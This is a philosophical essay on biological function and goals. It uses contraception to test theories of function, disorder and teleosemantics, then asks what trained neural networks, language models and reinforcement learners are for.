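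Pumping is a function of the heart because it helps explain why some animals left more descendants than others. Reproducing can't explain that difference, because reproducing is leaving descendants. So although each of us exists because our ancestors reproduced, just as each heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, this doesn't show that reproducing is our function.

In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, Wakefield (2014) leaves open whether normal parts could in principle interact to produce a dysfunction of the whole organism. The couple's sound organs, desires and plans together produce no children, but we could count this as a dysfunction only if we already knew that the whole was for producing children.

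Some biologists come close to supplying the premise by treating organisms as agents whose goal is fitness. Alan Grafen has spent many years looking for formal links between the equations for changes in gene frequency and those for an agent choosing the best means to an end. If the links hold, biologists are justified in asking what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness.

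In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines this habit of treating evolved things as if they were conscious agents rationally pursuing a goal. An official summary of the book describes the habit as a valid heuristic when biologists use it carefully. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha thinks it is appropriate only where there is "unity of purpose". We can explain a person's actions by her beliefs and desires only if her mind is reasonably unified. Similarly, we can treat an organism as an agent only if there is a single biological point of view from which to do so. Organisms meet this condition more readily than genes or groups.

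A woman's heart, lungs and ovaries all evolved because they helped her ancestors leave descendants. But anyone who tried to predict her behaviour by asking what would maximise her own descendants would wrongly expect her not to take the pill, even if she took it every morning for thirty years.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, notes that Okasha surveys several notions of agency, including goal-directedness, flexible behaviour and adaptedness. When a bird builds a nest, its goal, its flexible behaviour and its adaptations all serve reproduction. The woman on the pill has a body adapted to having children, but her goal is to stay childless, and she adjusts her behaviour to achieve it, setting an alarm when she travels so that she doesn't miss a dose. Showing that she is well adapted for reproduction therefore doesn't show that reproduction is her goal.

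Treating something as if it had a goal also doesn't set a standard that it can fail to meet. A river behaves as if it were trying to reach the sea, but nobody thinks a lake is a river that has gone wrong. Even if people did have the function of reproducing, a malfunction would require an inability to reproduce, and the woman on the pill keeps that ability because she can stop taking it.

### Boorse and Cummins

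These verdicts assume that functions depend on past selection. The best-known alternative in medicine is the philosopher Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory. As Veit sets it out, a part's normal function is what such parts typically contribute to survival or reproduction in people of the same sex and age group. Someone is healthy if each internal part is ready to perform its normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency. An internal state that reduces this readiness is pathological.

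On Boorse's theory, condoms and celibacy leave people healthy, because they don't change any internal part's readiness to function. A vasectomy is pathological, and the effect of the pill apparently is too, because a thirty-year-old woman who takes it is not ready to release an egg as women her age typically are. A sixty-year-old woman who cannot ovulate has no pathology, because other women her age can't either.

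The two theories therefore treat the pill differently. On the selected-effect theory, the ovaries are not malfunctioning, because they would work in Normal conditions. Boorse instead judges them by what they are ready to do in the body as it is. I don't put much weight on this difference, because Boorse uses "pathological" as a technical term that doesn't imply the condition is bad. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, counts a donor's missing kidney as a disorder, even though the donor may feel well and be proud of the gift. Presumably he would say the same of a man who is happy with his vasectomy.

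On his theory, suppressed ovulation would stop being pathological if nearly every woman of thirty took the pill, because it would then be typical. This is awkward, since nothing would have changed in the women who were already taking it. Matthewson and Griffiths similarly object that parasites would no longer count as causing disease once they had infested everyone for long enough.

On Cummins's account, the man's tubes lost the function of carrying sperm when he had his vasectomy, so they are not malfunctioning. The investigator also chooses what to explain on his account, so if we want to know how a couple avoid conceiving, the pill has a function, and so does the brain's response to its hormones.

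Some who favour this approach would reject the question about the couple. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning, so they would give much the same answers as Boorse.

### How long before a function lapses?

If only recent selection determines a trait's function, a trait can lose a function it once had, as penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. So if contraception became common enough for long enough, perhaps ovaries would no longer be for producing children.

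But contraception could never have this effect on ovaries, however long people used it, because every child still comes from an egg. A woman born without working ovaries would have no genetic children, whether women in her population averaged six children or one and a half. Selection depends on how many children she has compared with other women, so her disadvantage is total in both cases.

This kind of selection, called maintenance selection, removes harmful mutations as they arise rather than spreading anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it can continue after a trait has become universal. Schwartz adds that when there happens to be no variation for selection to work on, a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful, as ovaries plainly do.

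Fertility treatment threatens old biological functions more than contraception does. In IVF, doctors collect eggs from the ovaries, fertilise them in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb, so the fallopian tubes play no part. If everybody conceived this way, selection would no longer favour open tubes, and the tubes could eventually lose their function.

Selection could also stop favoring sexual desire for its effect on births. If contraception were perfect and universal, people would conceive only when they had decided to, and those with stronger sexual desire might have no more children than anyone else.

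How long its function would last depends on what counts as recent. If recent means the last ten generations, the function would lapse after ten generations without that selection, or about 250 to 300 years. If it means the last hundred, that would take 2,500 to 3,000 years. The pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago, and the period without that selection has hardly begun, because many children are still conceived by parents who were not trying to have them.

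Even if the desire had lost its function of leading to children, it wouldn't follow that anything was malfunctioning, because a desire can't fail to perform a function it no longer has.

### Does a malfunction make somebody ill?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* observes that pregnancy is not a disease, although it has killed many women, and that women today typically use contraception to have control over their lives. So a doctor who prescribes the pill to a healthy woman as contraception is not treating an illness. But if a vasectomy leaves a man with a malfunction, his surgeon might seem to have given him an illness.

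Wakefield's theory of disorder avoids this conclusion. He holds that somebody has a medical disorder only if a part of them cannot perform its biological function and this harms them. Whether there is a dysfunction is a biological fact, but whether it is harmful is a value judgement. He accepts that a person can be completely healthy while having a diseased part.

The couple who use condoms do not meet the first condition, so their childlessness is not a disorder. This would be true even if everyone they knew thought, correctly, that they were ruining their lives, because people can make themselves unhappy without being ill. The man with the vasectomy meets the first condition but not the second. The woman with scarred tubes who longs for a baby meets both. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with infertility and genetics, describes another case, in which an anatomical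 anomaly makes someone infertile but may not harm them because they don't want children.

These are sensible answers, but they depend on who decides what counts as harm. Veit describes Wakefield's second condition as a negative judgement by sociocultural standards. In a village where everyone considers childlessness a disaster, the man with the vasectomy might then have a disorder, and he could cease to have it by moving to a city where people don't see childlessness that way. *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* (2024) argues that Wakefield should delete his remarks about social values.

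He could instead judge harm by the person's own interests. Dussault (2021), in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values*, raises the challenge that people's interests differ greatly, so what harms them seems to vary much more from one person to another than what is healthy for them. What harms a person can also change over time. Suppose the man has his vasectomy at thirty, and at forty-five he falls in love and wants a child. On this version of the theory, he has now acquired a disorder, though nothing has happened to his body since the operation.

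Wakefield might reply that a dysfunction is harmful if it is *liable* to cause harm, as a loose stair is dangerous even if nobody has tripped on it. On that view, the man had a disorder from the start, because there was always a chance he would change his mind. But every other man who has had a vasectomy would then have a disorder too, including those who never regret it.

Boorse would accept that result directly. He thinks the difference between a diseased part and a diseased person plays no role in medicine. If you have a diseased pancreas, you have a pancreatic disease, so you have a disease and are not in perfect health. In the vasectomy case, I suspect he and Wakefield disagree mainly about the word "disorder". Both could agree that the man's tubes don't carry sperm and that this doesn't harm him.

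Their dispute matters more if the wish for childlessness itself results from a fault. Boorse points out that a sexual orientation cannot belong to only a part of somebody, and the same seems true of a wish. Wakefield could not then say that the woman was healthy apart from one faulty mechanism, and would have to argue that she had no disorder because she was not harmed. He defends similar reasoning by the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who justified the American Psychiatric Association's 1973 decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder on the grounds that homosexuality was not harmful, whether or not it involved any dysfunction. By the same reasoning, a woman who was content without children would not have a disorder, even if her mother was disappointed, because Wakefield requires harm to the individual who has the dysfunction.

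## In what sense could selection history fix a creature's goals?

The woman who never wants children has working ovaries, a working sexual desire and a considered decision, and all of them go back in some way to ancestors who reproduced. Whether that history fixes her goals depends on what "fixes" means. It could mean any of four things:

- *Cause*: history causes a creature to have the goals it has.
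- *Content*: history settles what its goal states are about.
- *Standard*: history sets a standard by which its parts succeed or fail.
- *Reason*: history gives it a reason to do what selection favoured.

These claims are separate, though they are easy to confuse. For example, a harsh teacher may cause a pupil to want to be a lawyer, but the ambition is not about the teacher, and the pupil does not owe it to the teacher to pass the exams.

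### Causes and standards

Contraception is consistent with the claim about causes. Selection helped produce the couple's sexual desire. If it produced a liking for sex rather than for its results, that would explain why they still want sex when it cannot lead to a child. But selection is not the only cause of people's goals, since one identical twin may want four children and the other none, even though they have the same ancestors and almost exactly the same genes.

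Contraception may have changed what people could do more than what they wanted. A great-grandmother with nine children may have wanted only two and had no reliable way to stop. Smaller families may therefore not be further evidence that goals can change while genes stay much the same.

The claim about standards also survives, since a part can keep its function without performing it. But contraception doesn't support the claim either. Although we naturally say that the pill stops ovaries from doing their job, someone who thought organs had no functions could describe the same event as a fall in the number of eggs released. Contraception does show that a standard for a person's parts need not be a goal of that person, since a woman can know what ovaries are for and take a pill to stop hers from doing it.

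The claims about content and reasons are harder to assess. A story by Dennett helps with both, because it describes a machine that develops purposes other than the one it was built for.

### The sleeper and the robot

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection all that time, and you can't count on your great-great-grandchildren to look after it. You could build a fixed shelter in a good spot, which is roughly how plants live, but the shelter couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. Or you could put the capsule inside a giant robot that moves about like an animal, finding energy and avoiding danger.

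You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and yours must be able to compete with them for fuel and judge when an alliance would help. A robot this capable will form goals you never thought of. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to give up its mission and join a different cause.

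Philosophers such as Fodor and John Searle distinguish the meaning that human thoughts have in their own right from the meaning that a shopping list has only because somebody uses it to mean something. On their view, a machine has only the second kind, which they call derived, however clever it is. Dennett argues that anyone who says this about the robot must say it about people too:

1. The robot's goals, including the ones its builder never foresaw, derive from the builder's purpose of staying alive.
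2. People stand to natural selection as the robot stands to its builder. They exist because bodies like theirs carried genes into the future, and they have enough independence to make plans.
3. So if the robot's purposes are derived, human purposes are derived too, and they derive from selection.

In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls his surprise that philosophers mostly dismissed or ignored this as too radical. He credits Dawkins with the idea that we are survival machines for our genes, and says the biology behind it is uncontroversial.

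One objection is that the sleeper had a plan, whereas selection has none and genes can't think. Dennett regards this difference as an advantage. If every purpose came from an earlier mind, we would have to ask where that mind got its purposes. The series has to end in something mindless that produces purposes, and selection does this. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, although nothing represented that reason at the time.

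A reason of this kind can explain what a creature does without being the creature's own reason. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. Cuckoos do this because a chick without rivals gets more food, but the chick doesn't know that. Similarly, the reason sexual desire spread need not be a couple's reason for having sex.

Dennett's argument is about where purposes come from, and it does not imply that derived purposes match their source. A robot that has joined another robot's cause is not secretly looking after the sleeper. Dennett accepts that our interests as we conceive them may also diverge from those of our genes, although we would not exist without the genes. So the woman on the pill can be like a robot with a project its builder would not have chosen, even if all her purposes derive from selection.

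### How definite are nature's purposes?

If human purposes come from selection, they might be no more definite than what selection favoured. Dennett and Millikan disagree about how definite that is.

Dennett's example is a drinks machine, built in the United States, whose coin tester enters a certain state whenever somebody puts in a quarter. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal, so the tester enters the same state for quarter-balboas. Since nothing inside the machine has changed, whether the state means "quarter" and is mistaken, or means "quarter-balboa" and is correct, depends on what job somebody in Panama chose the machine to do.

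Millikan would agree with that. But Dennett adds that when the evidence supports two interpretations of a function equally well, no further fact decides between them, and he thinks the same is true of what people believe and want. To decide whether sexual desire is for sex or for children, he would presumably ask which interpretation makes better sense of what people do. By that test, the couple would want sex, because someone who interpreted them as wanting children would predict their behavior wrongly every month.

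Millikan and Dennett disagree about whether design or belief and desire comes first. We can predict what something will do from what it was designed for, as when we expect a smoke alarm to go off in smoke without knowing what is inside it. We can also treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act sensibly. Dennett thinks we need this second approach even to work out what selection designed. Millikan thinks this is backwards, because beliefs and desires are themselves products of design, and what selection favoured is a matter of historical fact.

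Millikan gives two main arguments. The first is that there are facts about why a trait such as an ancient crest or horn spread, even if we may never learn them. The second responds to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that what people mean is never fully settled, because one can reinterpret one of their beliefs and make up for it by reinterpreting others. Millikan replies that selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so there is nothing to reinterpret in this way.

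She accepts that selection can leave some things about a creature unsettled, but not that this makes everything else about it uncertain. A peacock's tail, for example, is an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A frog's signal may be vague between "fly" and "food", because one can describe what made its tongue-flicks useful at different levels of abstraction.

Millikan is surely right about missing evidence. But *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* holds that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with any serious interest of Dennett's, and if so, answering Quine does not answer Dennett. Contraception illustrates the remaining problem, because even with a complete record of why sexual desire spread, we would not know which link in the chain from sex to surviving children the desire is for. Millikan and Papineau both need a theory of how desires work with beliefs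 before they can derive a definite content from a definite history.

The woman's considered decision does not divide Dennett and Millikan. Both would say that it is a decision not to have children.

### A duplicate on the pill

Contraception refutes the crude version of the claim that selection history fixes the content of desires, which holds that every evolved desire is a desire to spread genes. It does not refute more careful versions, which hold that history gives sexual desire a more immediate object than spreading genes, and gives a new decision its content through older mechanisms or concepts. No real couple could refute these versions, because every real person has both a brain and a selection history. Testing them requires a hypothetical creature with the same brain but no such history.

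In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson gave a well-known example of an accidental double like Millikan's. He imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body breaks up, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" goes home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it would mean nothing by its words and have no thoughts, because it had never encountered any of the things it appeared to talk about.

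Now suppose that the lightning strikes near the woman on the pill. The next morning, her duplicate takes a pill. If you ask why, it says that it never wants children. When the chemist runs out, it tries another shop. Assuming that it wants to stay childless would predict its behaviour as well as it did the original's.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences*, states the challenge that such cases raise, which is that what a mind represents surely depends on its present structure and not on where that structure came from. If the duplicate takes the pill for the same reasons as the woman, her ancestry seems to add nothing to the explanation.

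Millikan argues that history adds more than this suggests. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks on it look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. If somebody had spilt the ink, the match in one corner would give you no reason to expect a match elsewhere. In the same way, she argues, a few sensible actions give us grounds to expect more only because we assume that selection, or something that selection produced, shaped the creature to act sensibly. So a person who watched the duplicate take its pill on Monday, and knew only that it had come together by accident, would have no reason to expect it to take one on Tuesday.

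This explains why we are entitled to trust what looks like sensible behaviour, but it does not show that the behaviour depends on history. Somebody who knew that the duplicate was an exact copy of the woman could safely bet on what it would do on Tuesday, because the two brains work in the same way. History explains why creatures that can keep to a plan exist at all, but how the duplicate gets from the packet to the glass of water depends on its present structure.

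### Is the duplicate thinking about pills?

Even if the duplicate behaves the same way, something may have to connect its inner states with pills and babies in particular. Millikan (2014) argues in *On Swampkinds* that present dispositions cannot make that connection.

Swampman's thoughts about "his wife" are supposedly about Davidson's wife because he responds to her in the right ways. But he might one day mistake her sister for her and never find out, so his actual responses are not a reliable guide. We also have to ask how he *would* respond in other situations, and decide which situations count. If any situation counts, we can include one in which he meets a perfect lookalike and greets her just as warmly. A natural answer is that only normal conditions count. For an ordinary person, we can at least look for these in the conditions under which people evolved and this person learned, but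 Swampman has no such history.

The pill raises the same difficulty. The duplicate would swallow chalk tablets of the right size and colour as readily as real pills. It would stop if told that they were chalk, but it would also stop taking real pills if falsely told that those were chalk. To infer from these reactions that it wants real pills, we have to count only the occasions when it is well informed, which assumes that its beliefs are already about pills and chalk.

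This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain content without any history, but it is a much weaker argument for *evolutionary* history. The woman learned about contraceptives from a doctor and a leaflet, and those encounters may be enough to connect her thoughts with the right tablets. Davidson was concerned with this kind of history, and he thought Swampman would only need time to acquire it. After a few months of visits to the chemist, the duplicate might have a wish that is really about the pills. Millikan disagrees, because she thinks evolved functions determine how learning gives a thought its object.

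On her definition, the duplicate's organs have no functions either. Thinking is no more the function of Swampman's brain than any other use it could be put to. A duplicate of the woman with scarred fallopian tubes would have equally blocked tubes and would seem to long for a baby just as much, but, oddly, nothing in it would be malfunctioning. A surgeon would presumably offer it the same operation. So even if history makes a blocked tube *faulty*, the case for treating it seems to rest mostly on what the patient wants.

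### How teleosemanticists reply

Most people feel that the duplicate wants to avoid having a baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander has tried to weaken this feeling by arguing that we habitually infer functions from appearances. In nature, everything that looks so intricately designed has a history of design, so we make the same inference in an imaginary case where it fails. This argument is persuasive about functions but less so about thoughts, because the duplicate may be conscious. If it feels relief when a pregnancy test is negative, it is strange to say that the relief is not about anything. Defenders of the theory can deny that the duplicate feels anything, or accept that it feels relief and deny that feelings need to be about something, but neither is easy to believe.

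Millikan and Neander also compare thought with water. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but there could never have been any, because being H₂O is what makes something water. Perhaps a duplicate with thoughts is equally easy to imagine and equally impossible. The comparison shows that intuition can mislead us about what is possible, but we still need independent evidence that selection history makes something a thought in the way that being H₂O makes something water.

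Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, says that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". On his view, teleosemantics is a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so he can allow that a Swampman would have thoughts. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, responds with a version of the objection that doesn't need a fictitious creature. Schulte objects that even the possibility of thought without selection would undermine the attempt to say what thought is. Schulte's objection seems strong here, because if the duplicate could want to stay childless, some feature other than ancestry would make that true of it, and the woman has that feature too.

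Functions can also be defined without reference to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, and a state that guides action represents a fact if carrying information about that fact would contribute in the same way. This theory treats the woman and her duplicate alike, but contraception poses a problem for it. Some state in the woman's brain guides her hand to the drawer where she keeps her pills. Carrying information about where the pills are lowers her fitness, so on a simple reading of the theory the state does not represent their location, although her hand goes straight to them. Nanay might reply that knowing what is in one's drawers would help in most other circumstances, but then he has to say which circumstances count, just as Swampman's defenders had to. A theory based on past selection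 handles this case better, since finding small objects was useful to her ancestors, whatever she does with the skill.

An online essay, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests that this is more a choice than a dilemma. People can tie meaning to past selection if they want accidental duplicates to lack it, or to present structure if they want duplicates to have it. Philosophers who think there is a fact about what the duplicate wants may find this too permissive. But the choice makes little difference to someone who mainly wants to know what a creature will do next, because the duplicate and the woman will do the same thing.

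### Can anyone rebel against genes?

Dawkins wrote in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that humans, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators, by which he meant genes and memes. In a note to a later edition he added that we do so in a small way whenever we use contraception. The psychologist Keith Stanovich made this the theme of *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He argues that some of our quick, automatic responses help spread our genes even when they are bad for us, and that slower reasoning lets us notice the conflict and put our own interests first.

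This is sensible advice. A man who craves cake at midnight can reasonably ask whether eating it would be good for *him*, and he needn't care that the craving helped his ancestors. But "rebellion" suggests more than a conflict of outcomes, because people rebel against somebody who gives them orders or claims a right to their obedience. Genes do neither, and they can't care whether the woman's family line ends with her.

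The sleeper in Dennett's story has a life to lose and is relying on the robot, whereas the woman on the pill has no such person inside her. If the robot could understand that the sleeper's life depended on it and had agreed to protect him, it might owe him something, and it would be fair to call it "rebellion" if the robot walked off with another robot.

Dawkins and Stanovich know that genes have no wishes, and they use the metaphor of rebellion to show that people can act against what selection favoured. But the metaphor can mislead. It suggests that obeying our genes is the proper course, so that using contraception needs a justification and having children does not. It also suggests that parents are still taking orders, yet a mother who longed for each of her five children has acted on her own desires as fully as a woman who wanted none. A woman on the pill is not defying all her evolved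 desires either, since she takes it partly to satisfy one of them, the desire for sex.

Contraception is not evidence against the claim about reasons, because what people do cannot show what they have reason to do. Millions of people ignore good reasons to exercise. But selection history does not support the claim either. Functional norms are only descriptive, so anyone who thinks the woman ought to have children needs a further premise. If that premise were that people should do whatever spreads their genes, they would have to donate sperm and eggs as well as give up the pill. People who object to contraception hardly ever believe this. They usually appeal to God, marriage or family duty, and those arguments would be just as good or bad if selection had never happened. Her mother's hope for a grandchild may give the woman some reason to reconsider, because a grandchild would make her mother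 happy.

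## What is a trained neural network for?

A spam filter can do its job well or badly, as a heart can, but the source of the filter's job is harder to identify. The company that built it had a purpose in mind, as a toolmaker does with a hammer. But the filter's rules for sorting messages developed through training rather than being written by anyone. Training preserved whatever helped the filter give the right answers, which is a little like the selection history that gives hearts their function. The company's purpose and the training usually agree. When they don't, it is unclear what the filter is for, and so whether it is malfunctioning.

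### How training changes a network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple calculations joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one calculation affects the next. The weights usually start at random values, and training adjusts them.

In supervised learning, the network receives an input along with the correct output, such as a photograph with the label "panda". A formula called the loss measures how far the network's own output was from the correct one. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight *w*, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

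new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss as *w* changes),

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a tiny network has one weight, *w*, and predicts taxi fares by multiplying the distance in miles by *w*. If *w* starts at 1, the network predicts £2 for a two-mile ride that actually cost £6. The loss, taken here as the square of the error, is 16, and its slope with respect to *w* is −16. With the learning rate *η* at 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The prediction becomes £3.60 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training on more rides at £3 a mile would bring *w* close to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

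Language models first learn in much the same way from ordinary text, in a stage called pretraining. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that receives the opening of *Anna Karenina* as far as "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". Training raises the probability that the model assigns to "way". Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word.

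In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct output. The system chooses an action, which affects what it encounters next, and receives a number called the reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a common method called Q-learning. The system estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After acting, it adjusts its estimate for that action in the direction of

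*R* + *γ* × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for the action just taken),

where *R* is the reward it has just received and *γ* is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose opening a door in a game earns 10 points and ends the round. The player needs a key to open it, but picking up the key earns nothing. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the formula's result. The first time the player opens the door, the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the player picks up the key, the estimate for doing so rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25. The player becomes more likely to pick up the key because doing so leads to opening the door, although picking it up has never earned a point.

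### Is training a kind of selection?

Natural selection changes a population, whereas training changes a single network, whose weights do not reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein still describe training as a form of artificial selection, because it tends to keep weights that reduce errors. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent moves weights towards a lower loss. But they think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

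The difference may also matter because selection can favour a mutation only after it has occurred and done well, while gradient descent calculates what a slightly different weight *would* do. The taxi network's weight moved to 1.8 before the network had made any predictions with that value, so past success can't explain the new value. This matters less after a long training run, because a weight stays roughly where it is if its value keeps the loss low and otherwise moves again. The final weights therefore have their values largely because of how well those and similar values performed.

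The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a theory of function that doesn't require reproduction. On his view, a disposition can acquire a function when some process makes it persist because of its effects. Shea counts natural selection, contributions to an organism's own survival, and learning from feedback as such processes. Garson's proposal about connections between nerve cells relies on a similar idea.

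Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Butlin repeats Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though nobody thinks the leak is *for* poisoning people. Shea avoids giving such a leak a function by naming the particular processes that confer functions. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied circumstances. Butlin adds that learning always originates in natural selection or deliberate design.

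Neural networks can contain something very like the gas leak. One common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is below a threshold. If its weights change so that its input is always below the threshold, small adjustments to them don't affect the loss, so gradient descent stops changing them. Engineers call this a dead unit. It persists because its constant zero output prevents training from correcting it, even if that output doesn't help the network do anything. So we can't assume that every part of a trained network has a function. A part has a function only if it persisted because it helped to lower the loss or earn reward.

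### Predicting text and tracking facts

Suppose somebody asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and a group of its weights helps it answer "Canberra". Those weights may have survived training because they lowered the loss. They did this by making the right next word more probable, perhaps by encoding which cities are capitals.

Lowering the loss, like inclusive fitness, is better understood as the test an effect must pass to become a function than as the function of a network's weights. Useful weights in every network lower some loss, so if that were their function, a spam filter and a chess program would be for the same thing. Spreading genes was a poor candidate for the function of hunger for the same reason.

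Predicting text is a more specific candidate for what a language model is for. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" argue that a model trained only to predict words can represent nothing but patterns of words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient means of predicting words. For example, some understanding of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. Training might then retain states that track physical facts, much as selection favoured eyes because animals that could see left more descendants.

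Their main evidence comes from a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Since a probe might find information that the network never uses, they also altered the activity to match a different position, and the network's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the network was using a representation of the board. But Othello has few rules and no exceptions to them, so it is much easier to represent than the world described on the internet.

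Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the states of a system that has only received text could be about anything other than text. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next word or part of a word, from its *ultimate* functions, the broader tasks it performs by doing so. They tentatively suggest that predicting legal moves became an ultimate function of the Othello network, because learning the rules was the most efficient way to reduce its errors. They are more cautious about pretraining on ordinary text.

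Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that pretraining supports only the task of producing probable words, because it rewards a common falsehood as readily as a common truth. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to state facts, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable next word.

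Even so, a model could perform that task using an accurate internal map of countries and capitals. It might depart from the map only when the text seems to be by somebody bad at geography. Or it might have no map and rely entirely on which words tend to appear together. Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal states to match either the real geography or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves its predictions more. Australia would be a useful case because "Sydney" may well appear alongside "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does.

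In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted a model's internal representation of a city's location away from the true position, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored the models on whether their answers were true, although pretraining had only taught the models to give probable ones. They also didn't test whether disturbing the word statistics would have done as much damage.

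### What human feedback adds

Many chatbots go through a further stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them, often by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly.

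Williams thinks this can give a model functions that concern the world, and so do Coelho Mollo and Millière. If raters mark down "Sydney" because it is false, its falsity is part of why training makes the model less likely to say it. A false answer is then a failure at something the model is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a chatbot trained only on text may be better connected to the world than CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, because they see no obvious way for CLIP to have acquired the function of getting facts right.

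But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose someone asks about a rare drug's side effects, and the raters prefer a confident but mistaken answer because none of them checks it. Training will strengthen the tendency to give that answer just as if it were true. So the training history seems to fit "give answers that raters approve of" better than "give true answers".

A defender of the factual function could reply that truth explains why raters approved of some answers, even if they sometimes approved of false ones, just as food explains why the frog's signal was useful. This reply works well for questions about capital cities, because raters can easily look up the answers. But raters approved of the answer about the rare drug because it sounded right. The model's function may therefore be to give accurate answers on some subjects and merely plausible ones on others, depending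 on what its raters knew.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that models can gain functions from a prompt. If a prompt gives several colour names with their numerical codes and then asks for the code for navy blue, the model often works out the pattern. Its answer can be right or wrong about colours, as well as more or less probable as text. The prompt doesn't change any weights, so the new function would disappear when the conversation ended. Selection does not easily explain such a brief function, because the model gets no feedback on its answer. Millikan's idea of derived functions fits better, because pretraining retained a general mechanism for continuing patterns, and that mechanism takes on the specific task of continuing this one, as a copying machine takes on the task of reproducing a particular drawing.

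### Which networks have goals?

Hearts have functions but no goals, and the same may be true of many neural networks. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents with goals and that supervised learning does not.

Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck in response to that state because eating the pellets is rewarding. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is an action because the state's correlation with red pellets helps explain why the bird learned to respond to it by pecking. But AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, also meets this condition. It learned to output "panda" when it was in states that correlated with pictures of pandas. Butlin thinks the theory must be too broad, since AlexNet isn't pursuing anything.

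AlexNet's training took no account of what its answers led to, since labelling one picture correctly had no effect on which picture came next. A system called DQN, by contrast, learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and it came to favour actions that made later points available, like picking up the key in the earlier example. Butlin holds that an agent is a system that produces outputs because it has learned to do well over a whole series of interactions, through a process sensitive to such consequences, and that its goal is greater reward.

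This makes agency depend on history. If engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's every move, the copy would not be an agent, even though it played identically. Butlin accepts that an accidental duplicate of a person would not immediately be an agent either. But DQN would still be an agent if engineers froze its weights so that it could no longer learn.

On this view, a language model that has only been pretrained is not an agent. It writes long passages by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to its input, but during pretraining its predictions never affected what text it received. Butlin mentions that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, but he doesn't say whether this made it an agent.

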